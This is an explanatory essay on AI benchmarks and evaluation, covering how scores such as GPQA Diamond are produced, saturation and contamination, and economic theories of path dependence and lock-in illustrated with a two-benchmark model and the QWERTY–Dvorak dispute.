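# Lock-in and escape in AI benchmarks and evaluation

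## Benchmarks, metrics and leaderboards in AI research

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed task, with test data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's outputs into a number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by those numbers. Researchers have judged new methods by benchmark scores since the late 1980s, and AI companies now publish these scores with most of the models they release.

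People have complained about benchmarks for decades. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reviews the complaints: fixed tests narrow research, competition for rank invites gaming, researchers tune their models to quirks of the test data, and good scores often fail to carry over to practical work. Hardt accepts all of them and still concludes that benchmarks have driven the field's progress. Criticism of particular tests has also had little visible effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from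 2025 and found that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after that report. Steady use would have put about half of the year's mentions after July anyway, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that developers did not drop the test.

A field may keep a measure that its own members criticise for several reasons. The measure may still be good enough for its purpose. Hardt notes that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another but that the ranking of models largely does, so a flawed test can still identify the better method. Or perhaps nobody has built a better measure with a reasonable amount of money and effort. The economics of technical standards suggests a third explanation, lock-in, a state that users do not leave on their own even when a better alternative exists, because anyone who switches alone loses more than they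 gain. Continued use is consistent with all three explanations, so a measure's popularity alone cannot show which one is correct.

### The parts of a benchmark and the path of one score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a convenient example. It is simple, and Baack and colleagues rank it second in popularity among the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements, behind a set of competition mathematics problems. The task is to choose the right answer out of four. The test data are the questions and their answer key. The questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, and are written so that an expert can answer them but a non-expert with a search engine cannot. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

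A score also needs a baseline, a reference value to compare it with. Blind guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions gets 25% on average, so a score of 25% shows no ability beyond guessing. When the research group Epoch AI combines multiple-choice benchmarks with others, it rescales their scores so that guessing counts as zero. For an accuracy $s$ on GPQA Diamond, the rescaled value is $(s - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, so 80% becomes about 73%.

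The remaining parts are the evaluation software, which gives the model the questions and grades its answers, and the leaderboard or table that shows the result. Older benchmarks also had a training set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes the classic form as a prediction problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric and a leaderboard. GPQA Diamond has no training set of its own because developers train language models on text gathered elsewhere.

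Epoch AI has traced how a published GPQA Diamond score is produced. The software first wraps each question in a prompt, whose wording differs among the common software packages. Some instruct the model to think step by step, while the code for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, asks only for the letter of the answer. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Default values range from 0 to 1. The software then sends the prompt to a company that hosts the model, and errors are surprisingly common at this stage. Some hosts return empty replies or cut long ones short, and in Epoch's comparison of hosts, a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer. Finally, a text-matching program searches the reply for the chosen letter, and the evaluator averages the results of several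 complete runs.

Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%, but it could not distinguish these differences from chance. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, an accuracy of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 198} \approx 0.028$, or 2.8 percentage points, so two models a few points apart may well be equally good.

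The last step is publication, usually by the developer. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs, and attributed the gap to evaluation settings that testers often leave unreported. Such gaps seem to be the exception on this benchmark. In a separate check of top models, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the developers' figures and its own, though the check was too small to detect a discrepancy of a few points.

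Results tables usually name only the model, but a score also depends on the software and settings used to run the test. MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, had at least three implementations. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared them to settle a dispute over scores. To address the same problem, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix faults in real software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, shifts the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

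### Who uses the scores

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the parties involved in AI evaluation as the basis for a computer simulation. The map is more a reasoned sketch than a survey, but other evidence fills in much of it.

Benchmark makers gain influence when others adopt their test, since a widely used test defines what counts as progress. They also need money, which sometimes comes from the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath result at the end of 2024, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Companies also write many of the tests. In the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected, 43.9%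 of authors work in industry and 39.0% in academia.

Model developers want benchmark scores for two purposes. While they build a model, they need a cheap, frequent signal of whether a change has helped, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gives as one attraction of benchmarks. When they release it, they want a favourable comparison. The second purpose shows in which results they publish. Of the 231 benchmarks collected by Baack and colleagues, 63.2% were each used by only one developer. Developers also label benchmarks inconsistently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cite LiveCodeBench, a programming test, present it as one, while others list it under reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

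Reviewers of research papers want a quick, defensible basis for their verdicts. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a new best score became necessary, but not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences. Funders want to know what their money has bought and where to put more of it. Buyers cannot readily judge a model's quality for themselves, which makes it what economists call a credence good, so they use the score as a stand-in. Regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly either, as Dave and colleagues point out, so they work from published results, audits and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

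Nearly all of these parties want the same test applied to every system, except the developer when releasing one. Funders were the first to get a common test.

### From audience reaction to held-out data

Researchers shared test data before benchmarking became an established practice. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Highleyman later posted copies on punch cards to other laboratories. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how one recipient, Woody Bledsoe, built a recogniser using the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, with an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow then used the same split and got an error rate of 41.7%. The two results were properly comparable, but probably fewer than twenty copies of the data ever existed, and the idea lapsed.

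For most of the next three decades, researchers and funders judged AI work informally. Koch and Peterson, drawing on 45 interviews and archives, describe a field of rival schools that demonstrated their programs on toy problems and had no agreed way to settle arguments. The main funder, the US military's research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few laboratories with few conditions. Some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by the speaker's confidence and the other grantees' facial expressions. After the promises of the early 1980s went unmet, much of the money disappeared.

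DARPA first used what later writers call the common task framework in speech recognition. The agency set a task, researchers built systems for it, and a program counted the words each system transcribed correctly from recordings that no competitor had seen. The team with the highest count won the grant, and every team had to share its methods. Koch and Peterson credit the proposal to Allen Sears in 1985 and the first competition, in 1987, to Charles Wayne; Hardt and Recht credit Wayne with the idea. Two systems competed in 1987, a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next, against a larger field. Researchers knew that word accuracy was a crude metric because it ignored whether a missed word mattered, but it settled a years-long debate over which approach worked better.

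The held-out recordings guarded against systems that had merely memorised their examples, and automatic scoring made the test easy to repeat. The linguist Kenneth Church recalled that researchers who had objected to a test twice a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. The practice also spread without DARPA's involvement. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began to distribute a collection of datasets, and by 1995 speakers at the field's main conference were complaining that it encouraged dull papers with tiny improvements. MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, followed in 1998. LeCun, one of its makers, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website.

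The 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, secured the method's standing. Entrants in this yearly contest had to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. A neural network now known as AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it was far larger and was trained on graphics processors. Within about a year, research on neural networks was growing rapidly. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking went on to narrow AI to this one approach, but they do not dispute that it produced rapid progress.

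Language models have weakened the original safeguards of this arrangement. DARPA's competitors could not have seen the test recordings, whereas developers now train on text from the open web, where many test questions also appear. Benchmarks such as SuperGLUE (2019) and MMLU combine many tasks into one figure, and Hardt warns that in rankings of this type, merely adding weak models can change the order at the top. Results have also moved from refereed papers to company announcements. To identify the benchmarks that leading developers treat as important, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected the tests that appeared in the headline tables of at least two of five release reports. Old tests remain in use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks that Google and Anthropic used for models they released in February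 2026. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026) that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by the middle of that year.

### Saturated measures and misleading measures

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. Critics often conflate saturation with misleading scores. A misleading benchmark still separates systems, but the order of their scores, or the gaps between them, does not match their differences in the ability people think it measures.

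GPQA Diamond is now clearly saturated. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and its archived page, *GPQA Diamond*, listed the top three scores on September 1, 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are separated by one and a half questions out of 198, far too little to rank the three models. The test could still distinguish any of the three from a much weaker model, so saturation depends on which systems are being compared.

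OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding test, in August 2024, and model releases came to report scores on it as standard. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen the test material in training. A model that remembers a fix can outscore a model that is better at programming but has to work the fix out. A later OpenAI post also mentions faults in the test's design. OpenAI competes on these scores, so it is hardly a neutral judge of which ones should count, but in this case it was withdrawing support from a test it had produced.

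Harder questions restore the spread between good systems' scores, and more questions or more runs reduce the noise. Neither helps against contamination if the new questions leak as the old ones did. Repeating a contaminated test makes the score more precise, but the score still doesn't measure what the test was meant to measure.

Saturation and contamination are hard to separate in practice. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites both as reasons for rebuilding the company's leaderboard. Models had reached the human baseline on several tests, and some newer models showed signs of training on test data. Leaked questions push scores towards the maximum, so contamination can look like progress. Faulty answer keys lower the score that a model can reach by answering correctly. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three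 easier tiers, and Epoch AI rescales the scores to allow for it. At that error rate, a system that solved every sound problem would score about 57%, so the benchmark could saturate while its published scores still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

Whether a benchmark score misleads also depends on what people claim it shows. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that a score supports a prediction about new cases from the same source if the test data are independent of the model, representative and numerous enough. Any wider claim needs further assumptions, above all that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers built GPQA for experiments on how people might supervise a model whose answers even experts struggle to check. Developers cite GPQA scores as evidence of general reasoning, a different claim that needs its own support.

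Anyone can spot saturation in a published table, but detecting a misleading score takes outside evidence, which is expensive to collect. For ImageNet, researchers built a new test set using the original procedure, and Hardt and Recht report that every model they tried lost a substantial part of its accuracy. The ranking of ImageNet models, however, largely carries over to other datasets. The accuracy figures were therefore a poor guide to how well computers recognise images in general, but a fairly good guide to which of two networks to use.

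## What path dependence and lock-in mean

In the 1980s, economists began using the idea of lock-in to explain why an industry may settle on one technical standard and keep it after a better one appears. They treated lock-in as one possible result of a broader process, path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome.

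If someone tosses a fair coin for long enough, the share of heads approaches one half, however the first ten tosses fell. Early results matter more when someone draws balls at random from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue, and puts each ball back with a new one of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next is two thirds. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different level each time the experiment is repeated, and the early draws influence that level most. David compared competing standards to an urn of this kind. Neither colour drives out the other in this simple version, so path dependence does not have to produce a single winner. A single winner emerges only if popularity reinforces itself more strongly than it does here.

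David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes lock-in as entry into a state that a system cannot leave without an outside force or a change in incentives. By this definition, the state may be the best one available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets. Critics of AI benchmarks are concerned with the last kind.

### Other reasons why a measure lasts

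Durability often looks like lock-in. In an encyclopedia survey, the economic historian Douglas Puffert calls durability the most trivial form of path dependence. A firm keeps an obsolete machine it has already paid for because running it costs less than buying a new one. The effect ends when the machine wears out. A laboratory that has automated a test may keep running it for the same reason, until the laboratory next rewrites its software.

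George Stephenson took the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it. Puffert points out that none of the track or rolling stock of the early nineteenth century is still in service. The gauge has outlasted that equipment because railways replace track and wheels at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

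The most popular test is not locked in if it is also the best one for its purpose. Slow change can also be mistaken for lock-in. Users who would benefit from switching even if nobody else did may take years to do it, because they have not heard of the alternative or have no budget for it. A steady decline in use suggests that people can leave one at a time, which lock-in would prevent.

A standard that is eventually abandoned may still have locked people in. David gives the example of American telecommunications, where the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined a system of regulation that had seemed secure. Likewise, a benchmark that everyone has now dropped may have locked in its users for years, until something outside their control changed.

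### Three sources of lock-in

David identified three conditions that produce lock-in, using the typewriter keyboard, a case that economists still dispute. The first is that the parts of a system depend on each other. An office got more from a typewriter if it could hire typists trained on that keyboard, and typists got more from their training if many offices had the machine. The second is economies of scale in use. As a keyboard spread, hiring and training for it became cheaper relative to its rivals. The third is investment that is hard to reverse. Manufacturers adapted to touch typists because rearranging the keys was less expensive than retraining the typists.

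All three have counterparts in AI evaluation. A benchmark score requires software to produce it and other models' scores for comparison. Each published result gives the next user one more comparison. A laboratory that has built its procedures around a test and has years of results on it cannot transfer all of that to a new one. According to Puffert, interdependence and economies of scale make gradual change impractical, and they make rapid change difficult because many people have to agree to it. Investments that are hard to reverse make switching harder for each of them.

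### Two benchmarks and a line of researchers

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) turned this reasoning into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In the model, people arrive one at a time, and each makes a single, permanent choice between two technologies. There are two types of people, with opposite tastes. Each person knows what both technologies are worth at that moment and must choose without waiting. Their order of arrival depends on events too small for an observer to see, so Arthur treated it as random.

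Suppose the technologies are two benchmarks, A and B, and the people are researchers, half of type R and half of type S. Type R might work on problems that A covers well, and type S on problems that B covers well. Every earlier user of a benchmark adds 0.5 to its value, because there is one more result to compare with. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier users, the values (chosen only for illustration) are:

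| Researcher | Value of benchmark A | Value of benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $10 + 0.5\,n_A$ | $6 + 0.5\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $6 + 0.5\,n_A$ | $14 + 0.5\,n_B$ |

At first every R chooses A and every S chooses B. Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be A's lead, which is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. An S researcher does better with A once $6 + 0.5\,n_A > 14 + 0.5\,n_B$, which means $d > 16$, so S researchers start choosing A when A leads by 17. By the same calculation, R researchers start choosing B when $d < -8$, or when B leads by 9. If the two payoffs are equal, researchers follow their own taste. Once A's lead reaches 17, every newcomer of either type picks A and the lead can only grow.

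A's chance of winning follows from an old problem in probability called the gambler's ruin, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. Let $p(d)$ be the chance that A wins when its lead is $d$. The next arrival moves the lead up or down with equal probability, so

$$p(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(d+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(d-1).$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line. The line runs from $p(-9) = 0$, where B has won, to $p(17) = 1$, where A has won, which gives

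$$p(d) = \frac{d + 9}{26}, \qquad p(0) = \frac{9}{26} \approx 35\%.$$

B wins the other 65% of the time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix on this random walk, also covers unequal numbers of the two types, but its formula for the equal case swaps A's and B's chances.

The field gets more in total if everyone uses B than if everyone uses A. The average researcher gets $(6 + 14)/2 = 10$ points with B and 8 with A, before the bonus for other users, which is the same in both cases. So about one time in three, the field ends up with a benchmark worth 2 points less per researcher, even though nobody in the line made a foolish choice. Type R researchers are better off with A, so the field loses as a whole, but not every member does.

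Early arrivals have a large influence. Four R researchers in a row at the start, which happens one time in 16, raise A's chance of winning from 35% to 50%. Four S researchers in a row lower it to 19%. On average, one benchmark has won after $9 \times 17 = 153$ arrivals. The result soon becomes hard to reverse. When A's lead has just reached 17, an S researcher prefers A by only half a point, and a small inducement could still change that choice. A hundred arrivals later, the preference is 50.5 points. Arthur concluded that modest taxes or subsidies, the usual tools of economic policy, cannot change the outcome of such a process once it has settled.

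The more researchers gain from using the same benchmark as others, the less the benchmarks' merits affect which one wins. With a bonus of 2 points per user instead of 0.5, type S chooses A once A leads by 5, and type R chooses B once B leads by 3. A then wins 37.5% of the time, and the race lasts only 15 arrivals on average. With a bonus above 8 points, the first researcher's choice determines the winner, and A wins half the time.

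Without any bonus, type R would always use A and type S would always use B, and each benchmark would end up with about half of the users. If extra users made a benchmark worse, say because heavy use leaks its questions, newcomers would tend to choose the less popular one and neither could take over. Arthur also notes that both options can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off. This may well happen with benchmarks, because a researcher who can already compare a result with two hundred others gains little from one more.

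Lock-in can also happen without chance. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that people adopted for good reasons and kept after conditions changed, such as the programming language FORTRAN. Suppose that, in the worked example, the first 17 researchers are type R and everyone after them is type S. A is the right choice for each of the first 17, and every S then picks A too, despite valuing B 8 points higher on its own merits. A benchmark that suited the systems of its day could likewise stay in use after those systems are gone.

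### Foresight, coordination and conversion

In his model, Arthur fixed the value of each choice at the moment a researcher makes it, so researchers have no reason to think about who will choose later. But a benchmark's early users benefit when others join, so they have reason to guess which benchmark will become popular.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) argues that foresight of this sort can prevent a bad outcome. It uses another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains value slowly, while B starts at 4 but gains value quickly, overtaking A after thirty adoptions. Short-sighted users all choose A, but users who know the figures and expect well over thirty adopters all choose B.

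Foresight helps less when researchers prefer different benchmarks. Suppose 100 researchers, half of each type, will eventually choose between the two benchmarks, and each benefits from everyone else who chooses the same one. An S researcher who expects the other 99 to use A will get $6 + 49.5 = 55.5$ points by joining them and 14 by using B alone. An R researcher who expects the others to use B will get 55.5 points by joining them and 10 by using A alone. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Both Arthur and David recognised that a standard can win simply because people expect it to.

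Liebowitz and Margolis's second argument is that an owner or other sponsor who stands to profit from B can pay early users to choose it. In the original line of arrivals, the worst case for B is that the first nine users are all of type R. The first would need about 4 points to choose B, the second about 3.5, and so on down to almost nothing, for a total of about 18 points. B would then lead by 9 and win. With 1,000 users, B is worth 2,000 points more than A, so a sponsor who could collect even a small part of that would profit. The sponsor has to know early on that B is better and needs some way to collect. Arthur excluded such sponsors by assuming that the technologies were open to all. Benchmarks probably fall between sponsored and open technologies, since many are free to use but their makers gain influence when others adopt them.

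Once everyone is on A, leaving takes coordination. If all 100 researchers moved to B, each S would gain 8 points and each R would lose 4, for a net gain of 200. An S who moved alone would lose 41.5 points. If all fifty S researchers moved together, each would still lose 17, because they would leave half of their comparisons behind. They need the R researchers to move too, and their gains would be large enough to compensate the R researchers for their losses. David notes that the obstacles to getting out can differ from those that led people in. Early on, many of the people who would have to agree are not yet in the field, whereas later they are all there but have to move together.

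A group can also get stuck when every member would gain if they all switched. Economists call this "excess inertia". Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that it can happen when firms are unsure what the others want, but not when they have identical preferences and complete information, because a firm that moves first can then be sure the others will follow. Suppose two laboratories share benchmark A, which is worth 10 to each of them. Sharing B would be worth 12, and using either benchmark alone is worth 5. A laboratory that moves first, and thinks the other will follow with probability $q$, expects $12q + 5(1 - q)$, which is more than 10 only if $q$ exceeds about 71%. If each puts the chance at 60%, both stay on A, although both would prefer to share B. A frank conversation would solve the problem here, but that is harder to arrange among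 hundreds of laboratories, some of which prefer A.

The order in which people switch can also make it harder to change standards. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a necessarily gradual move away from a standard that already has users. The first people to switch suffer most from incompatibility, because few others use the new standard at first. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the users of the old one. A field can therefore abandon a benchmark too early as well as too late.

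*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists the ways users of different products can become compatible. They can each choose independently and hope to converge, negotiate in a standards body, or follow a leader. They can also keep their different products and use a converter, or use several products at once. In AI evaluation, a converter would be a method that turns a score on one benchmark into a usable estimate of the score on another. Using several products at once would mean running and paying for both tests.

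In Arthur's model, a converter that carries a share $c$ of each comparison across gives a user of B $0.5c$ points for every user of A, and vice versa. This shrinks the bonus that depends on the lead from $0.5d$ to $0.5(1 - c)d$, so researchers defect only at larger leads.

| Share carried across | Lead at which A wins | Lead at which B wins | A's chance of winning | Average arrivals before one wins |
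|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 9 | 34.6% | 153 |
| 50% | 33 | 17 | 34.0% | 561 |
| 90% | 161 | 81 | 33.5% | 13,041 |
| 100% | No such lead | No such lead | Neither wins | No end |

A partial converter hardly changes which benchmark is likely to win. It mostly delays lock-in, which gives people time to learn more about both benchmarks. It also makes escape easier. If the converter preserves more than about 84% of the value of each comparison, a single S among the 100 researchers on A is better off moving to B, even if no one else agrees to move.

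### Regret and avoidable error

A field can end up with the worse benchmark without having made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence establish weak claims that nobody disputes and then draw strong conclusions from them. They distinguish three "degrees" of path dependence to prevent this.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, two laboratories might write equally good sets of test questions, and the field might settle on one of them by accident. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later learn that another choice would have been better. Third-degree path dependence is remediable error, in which people knew, or know now, of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it that was worth the expense and effort, but did not take it. Liebowitz and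 Margolis, who proposed these categories, consider only the third a market failure.

Together, the 100 researchers on benchmark A would gain 200 points by moving to B. If new software and repeated tests cost each of them 3 points, the move costs 300, and they are right to stay, whatever they think of A. If the cost is 1 point each, the move leaves a surplus of 100, and staying looks like an error. Liebowitz and Margolis would also count the cost of organising the agreement. If that exceeds 100 points, no feasible improvement exists. They expect few cases in which people fail to make a feasible improvement, because those who would gain from a change have a reason to pay for it, and in 1995 they knew of no convincing example in a market.

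David thinks this definition makes the category empty almost by construction, because rational people would already have moved if everybody knew that the gains would exceed all the costs of moving. He also objects to treating the cost of escape as a given, since the earlier choice may have caused it. The worked example supports this objection. When leaving A costs 300 points, Liebowitz and Margolis see nothing to remedy in the present, yet about 18 points spent at the start would have secured B. Their definition allows for remedies that people missed in the past, but only if somebody could have known at the time that B was better.

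The two sides also differ over who might supply the remedy. David criticises Liebowitz and Margolis for leaving out the economist Oliver Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties arrange among themselves and remedies that a public authority imposes. The omission is important for benchmarks because Liebowitz and Margolis rely on someone who can profit from the better standard, and a research community usually has no owner who would profit from a better common test. A funder or a conference might be able to organise a move that no laboratory would pay for. Liebowitz and Margolis's central demand is still reasonable. Anyone who calls a field's choice a mistake should be able to describe what the field could have done instead and what that would have required.

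### How to test a claim of lock-in

According to David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, a historian who claims path dependence needs evidence of two things. First, several paths were open at some point, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have returned to a common outcome. Second, the choice among them depended on causes unrelated to the consequences that matter now. The people involved may have had excellent reasons for their choices, as long as those reasons had little to do with the later outcome. Claiming that the process also went wrong requires evidence that the feedback which kept each path stable also kept independent users from correcting the result.

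The model with two benchmarks satisfies all of this by design, but real cases are harder to judge. Developers now treat GPQA as the test of general reasoning, although its makers did not design it for that purpose. Developers may still have picked it because it was the best such test available. If so, they chose it on merit, and the history of its design does not show whether lock-in occurred.

Economists also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Sceptics want evidence that the loss from a bad standard is large. David replies that they have no grounds for presuming it small, and that either claim requires a model of a world that took the other path. Such a model is nearly impossible to build for a technology embedded in a whole economy. Benchmarks are easier to study, because researchers can run older models that still exist on a rival test and see whether the ranking would have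 been different. They can still only guess how the rival test would have changed the research people chose to do.

The theory and the objections to it lead to five checks for an AI benchmark, metric or leaderboard. There is a case for lock-in if adoption brings increasing returns, a real alternative exists, and the incumbent is inferior to it. The lock-in is an avoidable error if people also knew the incumbent was inferior and had a remedy that nobody took.

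1. Increasing returns. Each new user has to make the measure more valuable to the next, by enough that someone who leaves alone loses more than they gain. Otherwise habit or money already spent is a better explanation for its survival.
2. A real alternative. Another measure has to exist, serve the same purpose and be affordable to run. If critics can offer only a proposal, the field lacks an invention, and coordination would not help it.
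3. An inferior incumbent. The established measure has to be worse than that alternative for the purpose in question. A list of its faults is not enough, because the alternative has faults too.
4. Known inferiority. Users have to know that the incumbent is worse, or have been able to find out at a reasonable cost when they chose it. If the evidence arrived later, the original choice was reasonable, and any error lies in keeping the measure since then.
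5. A feasible remedy not taken. Some person or institution has to have had a way to move the field that cost less than it gained. The cost includes new software, repeated tests, lost comparisons with older results and the work of getting everyone to agree.

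## What the disputed cases of lock-in established

Economists have tested the idea of lock-in mainly on one example, the QWERTY keyboard layout. David used it in 1985 to bring path dependence to wide attention, and Liebowitz and Margolis have disputed the example since 1990. The two sides often defended different claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

### QWERTY as David told it

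Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer and newspaper editor, developed the layout in the early 1870s with money from James Densmore. The manufacturer E. Remington & Sons bought the rights to their typewriter in 1873. Each key swung a metal arm, or typebar, up against the paper, and the typebars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. According to David, Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error until the jams became rarer.

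Later machines did not have this defect, but they kept the layout. In Puffert's summary of the argument, QWERTY beat its early rivals largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. That gave it an early lead in trained typists, and the lead grew as offices and learners followed each other's choices. In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout meant to reduce hand and finger movement. David cited experiments in which Dvorak's layout did far better than QWERTY, and he concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into de facto standardization on the wrong system".

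In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis easily refuted the popular story that QWERTY succeeded because of one typing contest, held in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a touch typist, won it on a Remington against a man who hunted for the keys of a rival machine, the Caligraph. But newspapers of the time reported many such contests, and in February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph. David, however, had given the Cincinnati contest only a small part in his account, as a demonstration that touch typing worked. Puffert points out that the critics never answered David's main historical argument, about who taught typing. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any maker did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

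### The trials of the Dvorak keyboard

The critics did much more damage to the claim that Dvorak's layout was better. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They mainly challenged a 1944 US Navy trial, the source of the claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak pays for itself within ten days. Several academic authors had referred to the trial, but the Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce the report. Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

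The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, starting from 29 words a minute. But the report measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used the averages of the QWERTY group's first four and last four tests because three of those typists had scored zero at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores alone removed almost half of the QWERTY group's gain, which would otherwise have been roughly 50%. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the QWERTY typists, or whether their machines were newly overhauled like the Dvorak group's.

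Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, he ran the trial himself, and American Heritage also attributes the Navy studies to him. Liebowitz and Margolis also had a cause, defending markets, but the difference in scoring doesn't depend on anyone's view of markets.

Strong ran a second trial in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, a US government agency that was considering a change of keyboard. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old speed. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports 52 hours for the Navy typists. Strong then continued the Dvorak group's training while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill practised on their usual layout. The QWERTY group improved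 faster, and Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

Strong's second group matters because typists get faster with practice on any keyboard. Two later retraining studies had no such group. Other researchers avoided retraining. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated an expert typist on a computer. *How bad is QWERTY really?*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, describes two more methods. Kinkead timed how fast people typed each pair of letters and calculated how fast they would type on other layouts. Cho gave QWERTY typists text scrambled so that they pressed the same keys they would have pressed on a Dvorak keyboard, and compared it with equally unfamiliar text that kept the main characteristics of QWERTY.

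| Study | What it did | Result for Dvorak |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | Retrained 14 typists; gave 18 others more QWERTY training | 75% gain against 28%, on unequal scoring |
| Strong, 1950s | Retrained 10 typists, then compared them with 10 on QWERTY | Over 100 hours to regain old speed, then slower progress |
| Western Electric, 1973 | Retrained 6 typists | 2.6% faster after 104 hours |
| Kinkead, 1975 | Timed letter pairs typed by 22 people | 2.6% less time |
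| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained typists | At most 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours |
| Norman and Fisher, 1981 | Simulated expert typing | About 5% faster |
| Cho, 2014 | Tested 15 people on scrambled text | About 5% faster; 12 of the 15 gained |

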